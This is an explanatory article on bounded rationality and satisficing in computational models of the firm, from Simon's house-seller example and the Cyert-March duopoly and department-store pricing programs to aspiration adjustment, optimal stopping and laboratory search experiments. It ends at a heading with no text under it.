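# Bounded rationality in computational models of the firm

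## What does it mean to say that a firm is boundedly rational?

Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by someone who lacks the knowledge and computing power to find the best option. The managers of a boundedly rational firm pursue aims such as profit, growth or survival, but they know only some of the firm's options and are often wrong about the consequences. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who received the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, built a theory of organisations on this idea. Since the 1950s, he and later researchers have also turned it into mathematical and computer models, in which simulated decision-makers look for alternatives, try some and learn from the results. In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Organizations*, Puranam, Stieglitz and colleagues (2015) counted about a hundred papers with such models in the leading outlets of organisation research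 since 1963.

Simon's main paper on bounded rationality, published in 1955, does not contain the term, as Giarlotta and Petralia note in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024). It first appears in a book he published in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economists often use the term differently, to describe people who still optimise once the cost of deciding is taken into account.

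### Why firms fall short of global rationality

Simon contrasted bounded rationality with global rationality, which means choosing the best of all alternatives while knowing their consequences, or at least the probabilities of those consequences. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what global rationality requires. The decision-maker must know every alternative and know, or be able to compute, what will follow from each. They must be certain how they value those consequences, now and in the future. They must also be able to compare very different consequences on a single scale of utility, which gives each outcome a number for how much they want it. A furniture company considering a second factory would have to list every possible site, size and opening date, work out how rivals, workers and customers would respond to each, and weigh the risk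 of debt against the benefits of growth.

Simon had run into the difficulty in 1934–35, during a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until an extra dollar brought the same return in both. He concluded that they didn't do this because they couldn't. Nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either use produced. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children play with adult guidance, and their rough ideas of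 what the money achieved were incompatible.

Two municipal officials are weak evidence about firms, but Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later found something similar among business executives who had read the same written case about a company. Most of those from sales and accounting thought the company's main problem was sales, while most of those from manufacturing thought it was internal organisation.

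A decision maker who has all the relevant facts may still be unable to work out the best choice. A chess player knows all the rules, but Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from a mid-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. A player who looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions could get by with examining fewer than a hundred lines of play.

The globally rational model of maximising expected utility may still describe behaviour quite well when well-trained people repeatedly make the same well-defined choice for important stakes. Puranam and colleagues take this point from Schoemaker's 1982 review of the evidence. Simon thought such situations were rare inside organisations.

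### Selling a house

Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* starts from the same elements as the classical theory: a set A of alternatives, a set S of possible outcomes, and a payoff function V that gives each outcome s a value V(s). A globally rational chooser who knows the probabilities takes the alternative with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of V(s) over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Simon narrowed A to the alternatives that the chooser actually considers, and then simplified V.

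In the simplest version, V takes two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so an offer of that much or more counts as 1 and a lower offer as 0. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level, the lowest result a decision-maker counts as satisfactory. Simon raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as 1, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. One of his replies was that offers may come one at a time, in which case a seller with an offer of $16,000 has no $25,000 offer to compare it with and only has to decide whether to accept or wait.

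In most models of global rationality, the chooser evaluates every alternative before picking one. Simon's house seller instead considers offers one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard, which Simon called satisficing. The choice therefore depends on the order in which alternatives turn up. Buyers determine that order when a house is sold, but the theory predicts less when the order is unknown. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move would also win, and Simon conceded that nobody can say which mate it will be without a theory of the order in which players examine moves.

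A fixed standard can also fail because no offer might ever meet it. Simon therefore let the aspiration level change with experience. It rises when the seller finds satisfactory offers easily and falls when they are hard to find, until an offer meets it. He admitted that this principle was vague and could be made precise in several ways. A seller might instead keep the standard and look for more alternatives, for example by advertising in another town. The more persistent the seller is, the more they adjust by widening the search rather than lowering the standard.

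We can measure how much a seller like this loses by comparing the result with that of a fully informed seller, whose best strategy Simon worked out in an appendix to the paper. On any day, the best acceptance price equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally from then on, so we can calculate it by starting from the last day and working backwards. Suppose the house has to be sold within three days and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $11,000, $13,000, $15,000, $17,000 or $19,000. On day three the seller has to accept any offer, and the average offer is $15,000. On day two, therefore, only an offer above $15,000 is better than waiting. There is a two-in-five chance of such an offer, averaging $18,000, and a three-in-five chance of having to wait for day three and its average of $15,000, so the expected sale price is $16,200.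 On day one the seller should hold out for at least $16,200, and the same calculation gives an expected sale price of $16,920.

A seller who accepts $15,000 or more on the first two days can expect $16,680. That is only $240 less than the informed seller can expect, and it takes no knowledge of the probabilities. But the $15,000 standard happened to suit this market. If every offer were $6,000 lower, a seller who stuck to $15,000 would refuse everything until the last day and get $9,000 on average, against $10,920 for the informed seller. Simon's remedy, which he described as a "bumbling kind of rationality", was to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually.

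The seller used the same rule in both markets, but it did well in only one. Simon compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the decision-maker's mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Petracca traces the history of this comparison in *A double-edged metaphor* (2024). To say much about how the seller will do, we need to know both its rule and what the offers are like.

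### From one seller to a firm

Simon thought that people's limited rationality explains much of why firms are organized as they are. If everyone in a firm were globally rational, he observed, the problems of its internal structure would largely disappear. Because people's rationality is limited, departments are useful for dividing a problem that nobody could handle whole, and targets are useful for replacing a distant goal, such as long-run profit, with something a manager can observe and measure.

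Simon developed these ideas with James March and Richard Cyert at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The research tradition they began, known as the Carnegie school, studies firms through the way people in them make decisions. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, describes its two central books. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon gathered what several disciplines knew about organisations and expanded on the ideas of search and aspiration levels. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of people with different goals who bargain but never fully settle their conflicts. Its members run much of the business by standard operating procedures, which are solutions that have worked before.

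The house seller has to find a buyer, but a firm already has a way of doing things, and its managers could carry on with it indefinitely. Cyert and March proposed that managers look for another way when performance falls below the aspiration level, and they called this problemistic search. On this account, managers of a company that aims for a 10% return start looking if it earns 8%, but leave its methods alone if it earns 12%, even when a better one is close at hand.

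Many models nevertheless treat the firm as one decision-maker. Puranam and colleagues think this is defensible when the firm is effectively controlled by a powerful individual or by a governing coalition with stable preferences and beliefs. Otherwise the modeller has to represent the members separately. An agent-based model is a computer simulation that does this and derives the firm's behaviour from that of its members.

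### The four parts of a model

Puranam and colleagues argue that all these models, whether they follow one decision-maker or many, have the same basic parts. The task environment is the true relation between the actions open to a decision-maker and their results. The representation is what the decision-maker believes about the available actions and their results. Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, likewise insisted on separating the real world from "the actor's perception of it". The decision-maker uses a choice rule to pick an action from the representation. A process of transformation then changes the representation, and sometimes the choice rule, in response to what happened, and the decision-maker chooses again.

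A bakery, for example, sends a van to one pitch every Saturday. The task environment contains three pitches, where the weekly profit is always $800 at the station, $1,400 at the market and $1,150 at the hospital. The owner has never thought of the hospital. She expects $1,000 from the station and, because of a discouraging story she heard, only $700 from the market. Her representation therefore lacks one of the actions and has the wrong profit for the other two. Her choice rule is satisficing with an aspiration level of $950. She goes to a pitch that she expects to yield at least that much, and if she knows of no such pitch, she looks for one. After each Saturday, she moves her estimate for the pitch she visited halfway towards the profit she made there.

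In the first week she tries the station because it looks good enough, and she earns $800. Her estimate for the station drops to $900, which is below $950, and the market is lower still at $700, so she asks around. Another trader mentions the hospital and guesses $1,000. She tries it in the second week, earns $1,150, raises her estimate to $1,075 and stops looking.

| Pitch | True weekly profit | Her estimate at the start | After week 1 and asking around | After week 2 |
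|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | $800 | $1,000 | $900 | $900 |
| Market | $1,400 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Hospital | $1,150 | none | $1,000 | $1,075 |

From then on the owner keeps the van at the hospital and earns $250 a week less than she would at the market. Her belief about the market stays badly wrong because she never goes there. A globally rational owner would have represented all three pitches and their true profits from the start. She would have driven to the market in the first week and had nothing to learn. Uncertainty alone would not change this. If the market's profit were $1,000 or $1,800 with equal chances, she would know those chances and still go, as long as she cared only about average profit.

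### Knowing too little and failing to maximise

A firm can fall short of global rationality by representing its options poorly or by not choosing the best option within its representation. The first can happen without the second. Suppose the bakery's owner always goes where her estimate is highest and never asks around. Given her beliefs, she maximises every Saturday. Her estimate for the station falls to $900, then $850, then $825, and approaches $800, but it never drops below the $700 she expects from the market, so the van stays at the station for good. Maximising on poor beliefs earns her $800 a week, while the satisficer, who searched because she was disappointed, earns $1,150.

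Puranam and colleagues call an incomplete or incorrect representation both necessary and sufficient for a model to be one of bounded rationality. They then call a failure to maximise "sufficient but not necessary". These claims conflict, because if a faulty representation is necessary, failing to maximise is not sufficient without one. The claim about representation is the better one to keep. It covers even the chess player who knows every rule but cannot compute where most moves lead, since that player has an incomplete picture of the moves' results. It also allows for the fair number of models whose decision-makers maximise within an imperfect representation.

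Simon even counted optimising in a simplified world as a way of satisficing. His example came from work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, published in 1960, on factories with fluctuating and uncertain orders. Such a factory can keep its output and workforce steady by holding stocks, but stocks cost money, and finding the best balance over time can require an intolerable amount of computation. If one assumes that all the cost functions are quadratic (built from squares of the quantities involved), the best rule is linear and easy to compute, and it needs only the expected level of future sales instead of the whole range of probabilities. This rule is optimal in the simplified model but at best good enough for a real factory.

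### Why write it as a model?

Puranam and colleagues argue that formal models make an author's assumptions precise and visible, and show how a system built on those assumptions behaves over time, which can be surprising. Saying that the satisficing baker "learns from experience and looks for something better when she is disappointed" doesn't tell us where her van ends up. If her aspiration level is $750 instead of $950, she stays at the station forever, because her estimate never falls below $800. If it is $1,100, her $1,000 guess for the hospital is too low for her to try it. With only three pitches, we can work this out by hand, but that soon becomes impractical for larger problems. Ten yes-or-no decisions about how to run a business make 1,024 combinations, and when fifty members of a firm learn at once, each may change the results that the others learn from.

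In correspondence quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon maintained that a program that simulates human thought is itself a psychological theory, just as the differential equations of physics are theories. If so, it must also be tested against evidence. A working program shows that certain assumptions lead to certain results, but researchers have to observe real managers to find out whether they search and learn in that way. Puranam and colleagues reported that, as of 2015, the predictions of such organisational models had rarely been tested directly.

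## How did the first computer models of the firm work, and did they predict real decisions?

In the late 1950s Cyert, March and their students at Carnegie began to write the decision procedures of firms as computer programs. One of their two best-known programs simulates two rival manufacturers over several decades, and the other reproduces the prices that a buyer set in one department of a store. Both appear in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which grew out of a set of papers from those years (Augier, 2013, *Behavioral theory of the firm*). Economists' price theory at the time mostly compared a market before and after some change, such as a new tax, and explained little about how a firm got from one price to the next. Cyert and March wanted a theory of that process.

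### Two firms in one market

*Models in a behavioral theory of the firm* (Cyert, Feigenbaum and March, 1959) describes the first of the programs, which simulates a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In the standard economic model, each firm knows the demand for the product and its own costs, and picks the most profitable output given what the other firm produces. Each simulated firm has only a rough idea of demand, which may be wrong, and guesses its rival's next move from the rival's past behaviour.

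Every year, each firm forecasts what its rival will do, estimates demand and its own costs, and sets a profit goal based on past profits. It then checks whether any plan looks likely to meet the goal and, if so, carries it out. Otherwise, it first looks for savings, then re-examines its estimate of demand, and finally lowers the goal.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm makes cans. Its rival sold 35,000 cases last year, and the firm expects it to sell 37,000 this year. The firm believes, correctly, that the price of a case in dollars will be 100 minus the total number of cases the two firms sell, in thousands. If it makes q thousand cases, it expects a price of 63 − q. Each case costs $23 to make, so it expects a profit of q × (40 − q) thousand dollars, which is highest at 20,000 cases. That plan would earn $400,000, but after some good years the firm's goal is $500,000.

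| Stage | Cost per case | Expected price | Best output | Expected profit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | $23 | 63 − q | 20,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| After finding savings | $21 | 63 − q | 21,000 | $441,000 | $500,000 |
| After revising demand | $21 | 65 − q | 22,000 | $484,000 | $500,000 |
| After lowering the goal | $21 | 65 − q | 22,000 | $484,000 | $480,000 |

The managers find $2 of savings per case, which isn't enough. They then persuade themselves that customers will pay $2 more than they had thought, which still isn't enough, so they lower their profit goal to $480,000 and make 22,000 cases. Actual demand hasn't changed, so if the rival makes 37,000 cases as expected, the price is $41 and the firm earns $440,000, below even the reduced goal. The firm starts the next year's round with new figures for price, profit and its rival's output.

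The managers revised their view of demand because they were short of profit, without having learned anything new about their customers. The mistake cost only $1,000 in this case, since the best plan with costs of $21 and a correct view of demand would have earned $441,000. Nearly all the improvement on the first plan came from the savings.

### Where the savings come from

A globally rational firm would have no savings left to find, because it would already have made them. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March explained why real firms still find savings by pointing to organisational slack, meaning resources beyond what the firm needs to keep going. A firm has to pay its workers, managers, suppliers and owners enough to keep them from leaving. In good years it usually pays some of them more, through generous budgets, extra staff or projects that nobody examines closely. When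 profits fall, the firm can cut some of this excess before it has to close a plant or default on a loan.

The duopoly model represents slack through unit costs, which rise gradually after a firm has been meeting its profit goal and fall when it misses the goal and searches. A firm's costs therefore depend on both its aspirations and its technology. If the can-maker's goal had been $380,000, it would have accepted its first plan without looking for the $2, and earned $400,000 instead of $440,000.

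Slack can also affect customers. Tuckman and Holmblad (1972), in *A Modified Simulation of Cyert, Feigenbaum, and March's Duopoly Model*, reran the model with different rules of thumb and market conditions. When slack pushed costs up quickly, the price rose, total output fell and both firms ended up with lower profit goals. They also varied how far a firm's estimate of the demand curve's slope was from the true value. A firm that misjudged the slope lost market share and profit, but large errors did less damage in proportion to their size than small ones.

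### The can industry

Cyert and his co-authors compared the early model with the American tin can industry, where the American Can Company, once a near-monopolist, had long competed with the younger and smaller Continental Can. They set up one simulated firm as the ex-monopolist and the other as the newcomer, and ran the program for several decades of simulated time. They then compared the newcomer's market share and the ratio of the two firms' profits with the historical record. They thought the simulated series followed the real ones surprisingly well, but did not regard this as validating the model.

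The modellers were right to be cautious, because they chose values for many of the model's settings without measuring them inside the two companies. These settings included the starting costs, the firms' beliefs about demand and how fast costs creep up. Such a model can follow two fairly smooth series even if the firms made their decisions differently. If a newcomer starts small and has room to grow, many different rules will make its share rise and then level off. The comparison shows that the loop can produce a history like that of the can industry. To find out whether managers at American Can looked for savings before they reconsidered demand, somebody would have had to watch them or read their files.

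### Rerunning the duopoly

The version in the 1963 book is fuller. Its firms decide on price, output and advertising, and have several goals that can conflict. Augier and Prietula (2007), in *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model*, examined the model's verbal description, flow charts and code. They found that it represents attention, memory, learning, routines and "metaroutines", which are routines for changing other routines. They called it arguably the first computational model to use organisational concepts within a substantial theory.

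Because the model is a program, later researchers could change one part and see what happened. Prietula and Watson (2000), in *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, ran pairs of firms that were identical except for one routine. Depending on the set of runs, the firms differed in how strongly they reacted to pressure from growing production, how far they adjusted the price when their goals conflicted, or how far they first moved the price after missing the profit goal. The more reactive firms had higher costs, partly because of slack and pressure inside the firm. Firms that did badly on measures of how well they functioned as organisations also did badly economically.

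Prietula and Watson then compared the simulated markets with eight stylised facts of oligopoly, which are broad regularities economists have found in markets with few sellers. The results were consistent with five and partly supported two more. This test is wider than the one on cans because it doesn't depend on the history of a single industry, but it is still fairly easy to pass. Simon argued in his Nobel lecture that broad facts about markets often can't distinguish between theories of decision-making. For example, demand curves slope downwards, as they would if every consumer maximised utility. But the economist Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that they would mostly do so under many other decision rules too, because a higher price reduces how much people can buy. The same may hold for some of the eight facts. A fact supports the Cyert-March firm only if a maximising firm, or one following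 a quite different rule of thumb, would have behaved otherwise.

Comparing the duopoly model with a maximising version of the same market comes closer to distinguishing between the theories. In *When behavior matters*, Prietula and Watson (2008) kept the model's economic parts, removed everything behavioural and solved the resulting game for two fully rational firms, first with cooperation and then without it.

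The difference between the two solutions is easiest to see in a simpler market, where firms choose only output. Suppose the price in dollars is again 100 minus total sales in thousands of cases, and each case costs either firm $40. If the firms cooperate, they make 15,000 cases each, the price is $70 and each earns $450,000. But if one firm sticks to 15,000, the other can earn about $506,000 by making 22,500. The non-cooperative equilibrium is the only pair of outputs at which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. Here, both firms make 20,000 cases, the price is $60 and each earns $400,000.

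Prietula and Watson found that the behavioural firms set prices close to those of the non-cooperative game but advertised less than rational firms would in either version of the game. An economist with data only on prices might therefore have mistaken these rule-following firms for rational competitors, but data on advertising would have shown the difference. The researchers also started the behavioural firms with the rational firms' choices, which changed their advertising more than their pricing. The behavioural firms made their highest profits when they started at the non-cooperative equilibrium.

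Rules of this kind can also do about as well as optimal ones. *A Comparison of Optimal and Adaptive Decision Mechanisms in an Organizational Setting* (1980) tested adaptive firms of the Cyert-March type against firms whose policies came from dynamic programming, the informed house seller's method of working backwards from the last decision. The adaptive firms made comparable profits when competition was strong or when their managers had high aspirations. High aspirations might help in the way they did for the can-maker, which found its $2 of savings only because its target was $500,000. But all of these comparisons are between programs, so they don't show how real duopolists decide.

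### Pricing to the penny

For the department-store model, Cyert and March studied one department of a large store, where they could observe the buyer who ordered the goods and set the prices. The buyer had targets for sales and average mark-up (the share of the selling price left after paying for the goods) and looked for remedies when the department fell short.

The department planned six months ahead, starting with an estimate of sales. The estimate for the whole period was the sales of the same six months a year earlier, minus half the sales of the last month of the previous six-month period. If those figures were $600,000 and $80,000, the estimate would be $560,000. For single months, the estimates for May, June, October, November and December equaled last year's sales, while those for January and July were half of last year's, rounded to the nearest $100. Because Easter changes date,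 the buyer made the spring estimates by matching the seven weeks before this Easter with the seven weeks before the last one. For late summer, the buyer matched weeks by the opening of the public schools.

These estimates tended to be low, and Cyert and March traced the bias to how the store treated its departments. Within limits, the store did not penalize a department for a low forecast. It criticized a department that missed a high forecast, and could criticize it further for failing to use the money the forecast had brought it. Someone who assumed that the buyer was trying to predict sales as accurately as possible would therefore have mispredicted the buyer's estimates, even with better data than the buyer had.

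The pricing rules were just as simple. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost $12 came to $20 and was priced at $19.95. For imported goods the divisor was 0.5, which made the same item $23.95. The buyer priced goods that no competing store carried one step higher on the department's list of standard prices. For a special sale, the buyer took roughly a sixth off the normal price and rounded the result to an approved ending. To clear stock that wasn't selling, the buyer cut the price by about a third and rounded it down to an ending reserved for marked-down goods.

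Cyert and March turned the rules into a program and tested it on random samples of items that the buyer had already priced. They gave the program facts such as an item's cost and type, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the buyer's price to the penny.

| Decision | Items tested | Exact predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price | 197 | 188 | 95% |
| Sale price | 58 | 56 | 97% |
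| Mark-down | 159 | 140 | 88% |

Matching prices to the penny is less demanding than it sounds. If prices end in 95 cents, the possible prices are a dollar apart, so a rule that comes within 50 cents of the buyer's price will usually match it exactly after rounding. Even so, no theory of demand available in 1963 could have come that close on nearly two hundred separate items. The lower score for mark-downs makes sense, because a buyer has more to judge when deciding what to do with unsold stock than when pricing a new delivery.

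### A trust officer and three cities

Geoffrey Clarkson, a doctoral student at Carnegie, applied the same method to a bank's trust officer, who invested money for clients. *Portfolio Selection* (1962) describes how he recorded the officer thinking aloud while choosing shares and wrote a program from the recordings. The program uses a client's circumstances to determine whether the account should aim for growth or income. It then goes through a list of approved shares industry by industry, applies a series of tests to each company, and buys shares in those that pass until the money runs out. Like the house seller, it satisfices, and what it buys depends on the order of its list.

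Clarkson ran the program on four accounts the officer had handled in 1960, and it picked most of the shares the officer had bought. He also checked whether it followed similar steps, by comparing its output with what the officer had said while deciding. The second comparison matters because different procedures can lead to the same purchase.

*A Computer Simulation Model of Municipal Budgeting* (Crecine, 1967) models the city governments of Cleveland, Detroit and Pittsburgh rather than one person. Departments request money with last year's budget in mind, the mayor's office adjusts the requests until spending matches expected revenue, and the city council makes a few changes and approves the result. The model has the same structure for all three cities, but Crecine estimated its parameters separately for each. A longer account, *A Computer Simulation Model of Municipal Resource Allocation*,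 describes his comparison of the model with several naive ones and its sensitivity to some of its parameters. He also studied the model's errors for signs of "unprogrammed" decisions, which had not followed the routine.

Comparison with the naive models matters much more for cities than it would for the trust officer. Five shares drawn at random from a list of eighty would on average include fewer than one of the five that the officer bought, so a program that gets most of them right has captured something about how the officer chooses. City budgets change little from year to year. If a fire department received $10 million last year and gets $10.3 million this year, a forecast of "the same as last year" is off by only 3%, so a budget model has to be judged on how well it predicts the $0.3 million increase.

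Budgeting in a large urban school system followed a similar sequence. *A Process Model of Budgeting in a Public School System* (1969) starts with preliminary decisions on departments' requests, then turns to a general salary increase and the cost of new debt. It compares total spending with forecast revenue only after these steps, and administrators then remove a deficit or hand out a surplus. Nobody weighs all the uses of the money against one another, as Simon had noticed with the playgrounds in Milwaukee.

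### Is a copy of someone's rules a theory?

A researcher who watches a buyer set prices by dividing costs by 0.6 can write a program that predicts those prices by doing the same, but the program perhaps doesn't explain very much. It doesn't show why the number is 0.6, whether the store across the street uses it too, or what the buyer would do if rents doubled. An economist might even argue that the number supports the theory of profit maximisation. If a 1% rise in price loses a shop 2.5% of its sales, whatever the price, the price that maximises profit is exactly the cost divided by 0.6. The trade could have adopted the rule because it was profitable, in which case the theory would explain the rule that the program only records.

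Simon gave part of an answer in his Nobel lecture, replying to economists such as Milton Friedman, who held that a theory of the firm should be judged by its predictions about markets, whether or not its account of decision-making is realistic. Simon pointed out that researchers can observe people making decisions, even second by second. Theories of maximisation and of bounded rationality both include specific claims about how people decide, so these observations can prove either theory wrong. On this view, finding that the buyer repeats last year's sales and divides costs by a fixed number is evidence about how firms decide. A maximiser setting each price from an estimate of demand would have had to collect information that this buyer never used.

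This answers the complaint that such a model is merely descriptive, but it doesn't make the model general. The 0.6 figure applies to one department, and Crecine needed separate estimates for each of his cities. The form of the procedure may apply more widely. The buyer, the trust officer and the city officials all relied on past practice or a short list of tests, dealt with one part of the problem at a time and stopped when the result was acceptable. This similarity supports Simon's picture of decision-making, but researchers from one small circle chose most of the cases. They also chose decisions that people make repeatedly, unlike the decision to enter a new industry, for which a company has no figure from the previous year to copy.

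A stronger test would be to apply the store's program to a second store, or to the same store after its costs had changed, and see which rules still predicted its decisions. The pricing rules alone would probably fail, since they include no way to change the 0.6. In the duopoly model, however, firms change what they do when they miss their goals. If buyers change their mark-ups for the same reason, the 0.6 should hold through a rise in rents as long as the department meets its targets, and buyers should reconsider it once the department falls short.

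## When does a firm start to search, and when does it stop?

To predict when problemistic search will start and stop, we need to know the managers' aspiration level and how it changes. Managers may get used to poor results and lower their aspirations, just as Simon's house seller lowers a price that nobody will pay.

### Aspirations that follow performance

The standard rule makes the new aspiration a weighted average of the old one and the latest result:

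new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1 − a) × latest performance

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, managers never revise their target, and if it is 0, they aim to repeat last year's result. Suppose a firm with an a of 0.75 aims for a 10% return but earns 8% every year.

| Year | Aspiration | Performance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9.13 | 8 | 1.13 |
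| 4 | 8.84 | 8 | 0.84 |

The managers become less dissatisfied although nothing has improved. If they search only when the shortfall is more than one point, they search for three years and then give up. If a were 0.9, they would search for seven years, so stubborn managers have more time to find something.

Under this rule, managers respond more to changes in performance than to its level. If the return falls by half a point every year, the aspiration falls too, but it lags, and the return settles two points below it, so the managers keep searching. If the return rises by half a point every year, it is soon about two points above the aspiration, and the managers see no reason to search, even if they earn 3% and their rivals earn 10%.

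The managers in the table would see a reason to search if they also looked at their rivals. Cyert and March's version of the rule gives some weight to the results of comparable firms. Researchers call a target based on a firm's own past a historical aspiration, and one based on other firms a social aspiration. If similar firms earn 10% and the managers give that figure half the weight, their shortfall shrinks towards one point instead of zero. But managers get no warning from comparison with rivals when the whole industry declines.

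### Learning how to search

*A model of adaptive organizational search* (Levinthal and March, 1981) simulates a firm that tries to improve its technology by refining what it has or looking for a new one. Its managers adjust their aspirations, change how they divide their effort between refinement and innovation, and become more skilled at whichever they practise. In such a model, the aspiration level affects both whether managers search and whether they regard their past searches as successes.

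In a much simplified example, a year of refinement always adds 0.2 points to a firm's return. A year of work on innovation has a one-in-five chance of adding 2 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds twice as much on average. If a is 0.75, managers who refine every year end up about 0.8 points ahead of their aspirations and are satisfied. Managers who try innovation have a 51% chance of gaining nothing in the first three years. If they then switch to refinement, they get better at it, which makes innovation look even less attractive.

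In 1992, Theresa Lant tested rules for setting aspirations against the sales targets of teams playing Markstrat, a marketing simulation game. According to Sakhartov and Folta's *Rationalizing Organizational Change* (2013), a rule that psychologists had proposed for individuals in 1944 predicted the targets better than Levinthal and March's rule for organisations or a model in which the teams formed rational expectations. Under some conditions, however, the models did about equally well.

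### Restoring an old level

Managers who search for improvements only after performance declines may just recover what was lost. Radner's *Satisficing* models a business whose performance tends to fall when its manager leaves it alone and to rise when the manager searches for improvements. The manager starts searching when performance has dropped a set distance below the level at which the last search ended, and stops when it returns to that level.

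Suppose profit is $100,000 a month and falls by $1,000 in every month without search, and the manager starts to search when it is down by $4,000. If each month of search adds $3,000, profit goes from $96,000 to $99,000 and then to $102,000, where the manager stops because profit is above the $100,000 target. The new target is $102,000, so monthly profit grows by $2,000 every six months, entirely because search overshoots the target. If each month of search adds only $2,000, profit returns to exactly $100,000 and the business never grows.

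In Radner's model, the monthly changes are partly random. Radner proved that a business with positive average growth has a chance of surviving forever, and that this chance approaches certainty as its starting performance rises. With zero average growth, a run of bad luck eventually ruins the business, even though its manager was satisfied at the end of every completed search.

Radner also considered a manager who looks after several activities and always works on the one that is doing worst, which he called "putting out fires". If any way of dividing the manager's effort gives all the activities a chance of surviving, this one does too.

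### How high should the standard be?

Economists and statisticians have used the theory of optimal stopping to work out the best standard for many search problems. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and pays 0.02 to see each one. A seller holding an offer of r has a 1 − r chance that the next offer is better, and a better offer exceeds r by (1 − r)/2 on average. Seeing one more offer is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2. The seller should stop once this is no more than 0.02, which happens when r reaches 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8.

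For any standard s, the average accepted offer is (1 + s)/2, and the seller sees an average of 1/(1 − s) offers, including the one it accepts.

| Standard | Average accepted offer | Offers seen | Cost of search | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

A seller loses more by holding out for a slightly too high offer (0.225) than by accepting too low an offer (0.09), because very good offers are rare and the seller pays for each search.

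The optimal seller and the satisficer both take the first offer that meets their standard, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching a single sale. They differ in how they set that standard. To work out the standard of 0.8, a satisficer would have to know what each look costs, how likely every possible offer is, and that these figures will stay the same. Simon similarly argued that his house seller would need almost complete information about future offers to work out the best price (as recalled in Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*).

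If the seller instead follows Simon's suggestion, starting at 0.95 and lowering the standard by 0.05 each time they refuse an offer, the average net return is 0.76. That is much better than sticking to 0.95 and only 0.04 below the optimum. The rule would also work in a market where nobody offers more than 0.7, while a seller who kept to 0.8 would pay for offers forever.

The best rule doesn't always involve an acceptance level, as Radner pointed out. For example, a seller might not know whether every buyer in town offers 0.4, or half of them offer 0.6 and half offer 1. If the first offer is 0.4, the seller should take it, because there is nothing better to find. If it is 0.6, the seller should keep looking, because the next offer has an even chance of being 1. A seller with a fixed acceptance level couldn't accept 0.4 and refuse 0.6. Radner thought that, because people commonly satisfice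 in such complicated problems too, theorists of bounded rationality should study what satisficing leads to there instead of solving for the optimum in ever more cases.

### Watching people stop

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. In a version with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time, and their choices were worth $3.12 less than the best option on average. When the list had 40 options with seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

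A final choice doesn't reveal how someone searched, so a second version of the experiment gave 76 other students two minutes in which they could change their selection as often as they liked. Payment depended on the option a student had selected at a random moment, which the student learned only afterwards. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, and their clicks left a record of the search.

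Of the 76 students, 68 switched from lower to higher amounts more consistently than random clicking would explain. The researchers then estimated one stopping level for each kind of list, using the same level for all 68 students. These levels correctly described whether a student stopped or went on in about 86% of cases with the easier sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

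The students' levels were not optimal, however. In the researchers' model of optimal search, the best level depends on the effort of examining an option but not on the length of the list. The students settled for less when the sums were harder, as the model recommends, but with the easier sums their level rose with the length of the list, from $9.54 for 10 options to $11.18 for 20 and $15.54 for 40. Their level should also have fallen during each round, because later selections were less and less likely to count, but the researchers found no sign that it did. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a long list is a reason to look around more. The students had seen a graph of how the amounts were distributed, so they knew more about their options than most sellers know about their buyers.

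Other evidence is more mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, point to strong evidence that job seekers accept lower wages as their search goes on, whereas standard models of the labour market imply that they hold out for the same wage throughout. Simon's seller would also accept less over time, but so would a maximiser whose savings were running out.

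### Used cars

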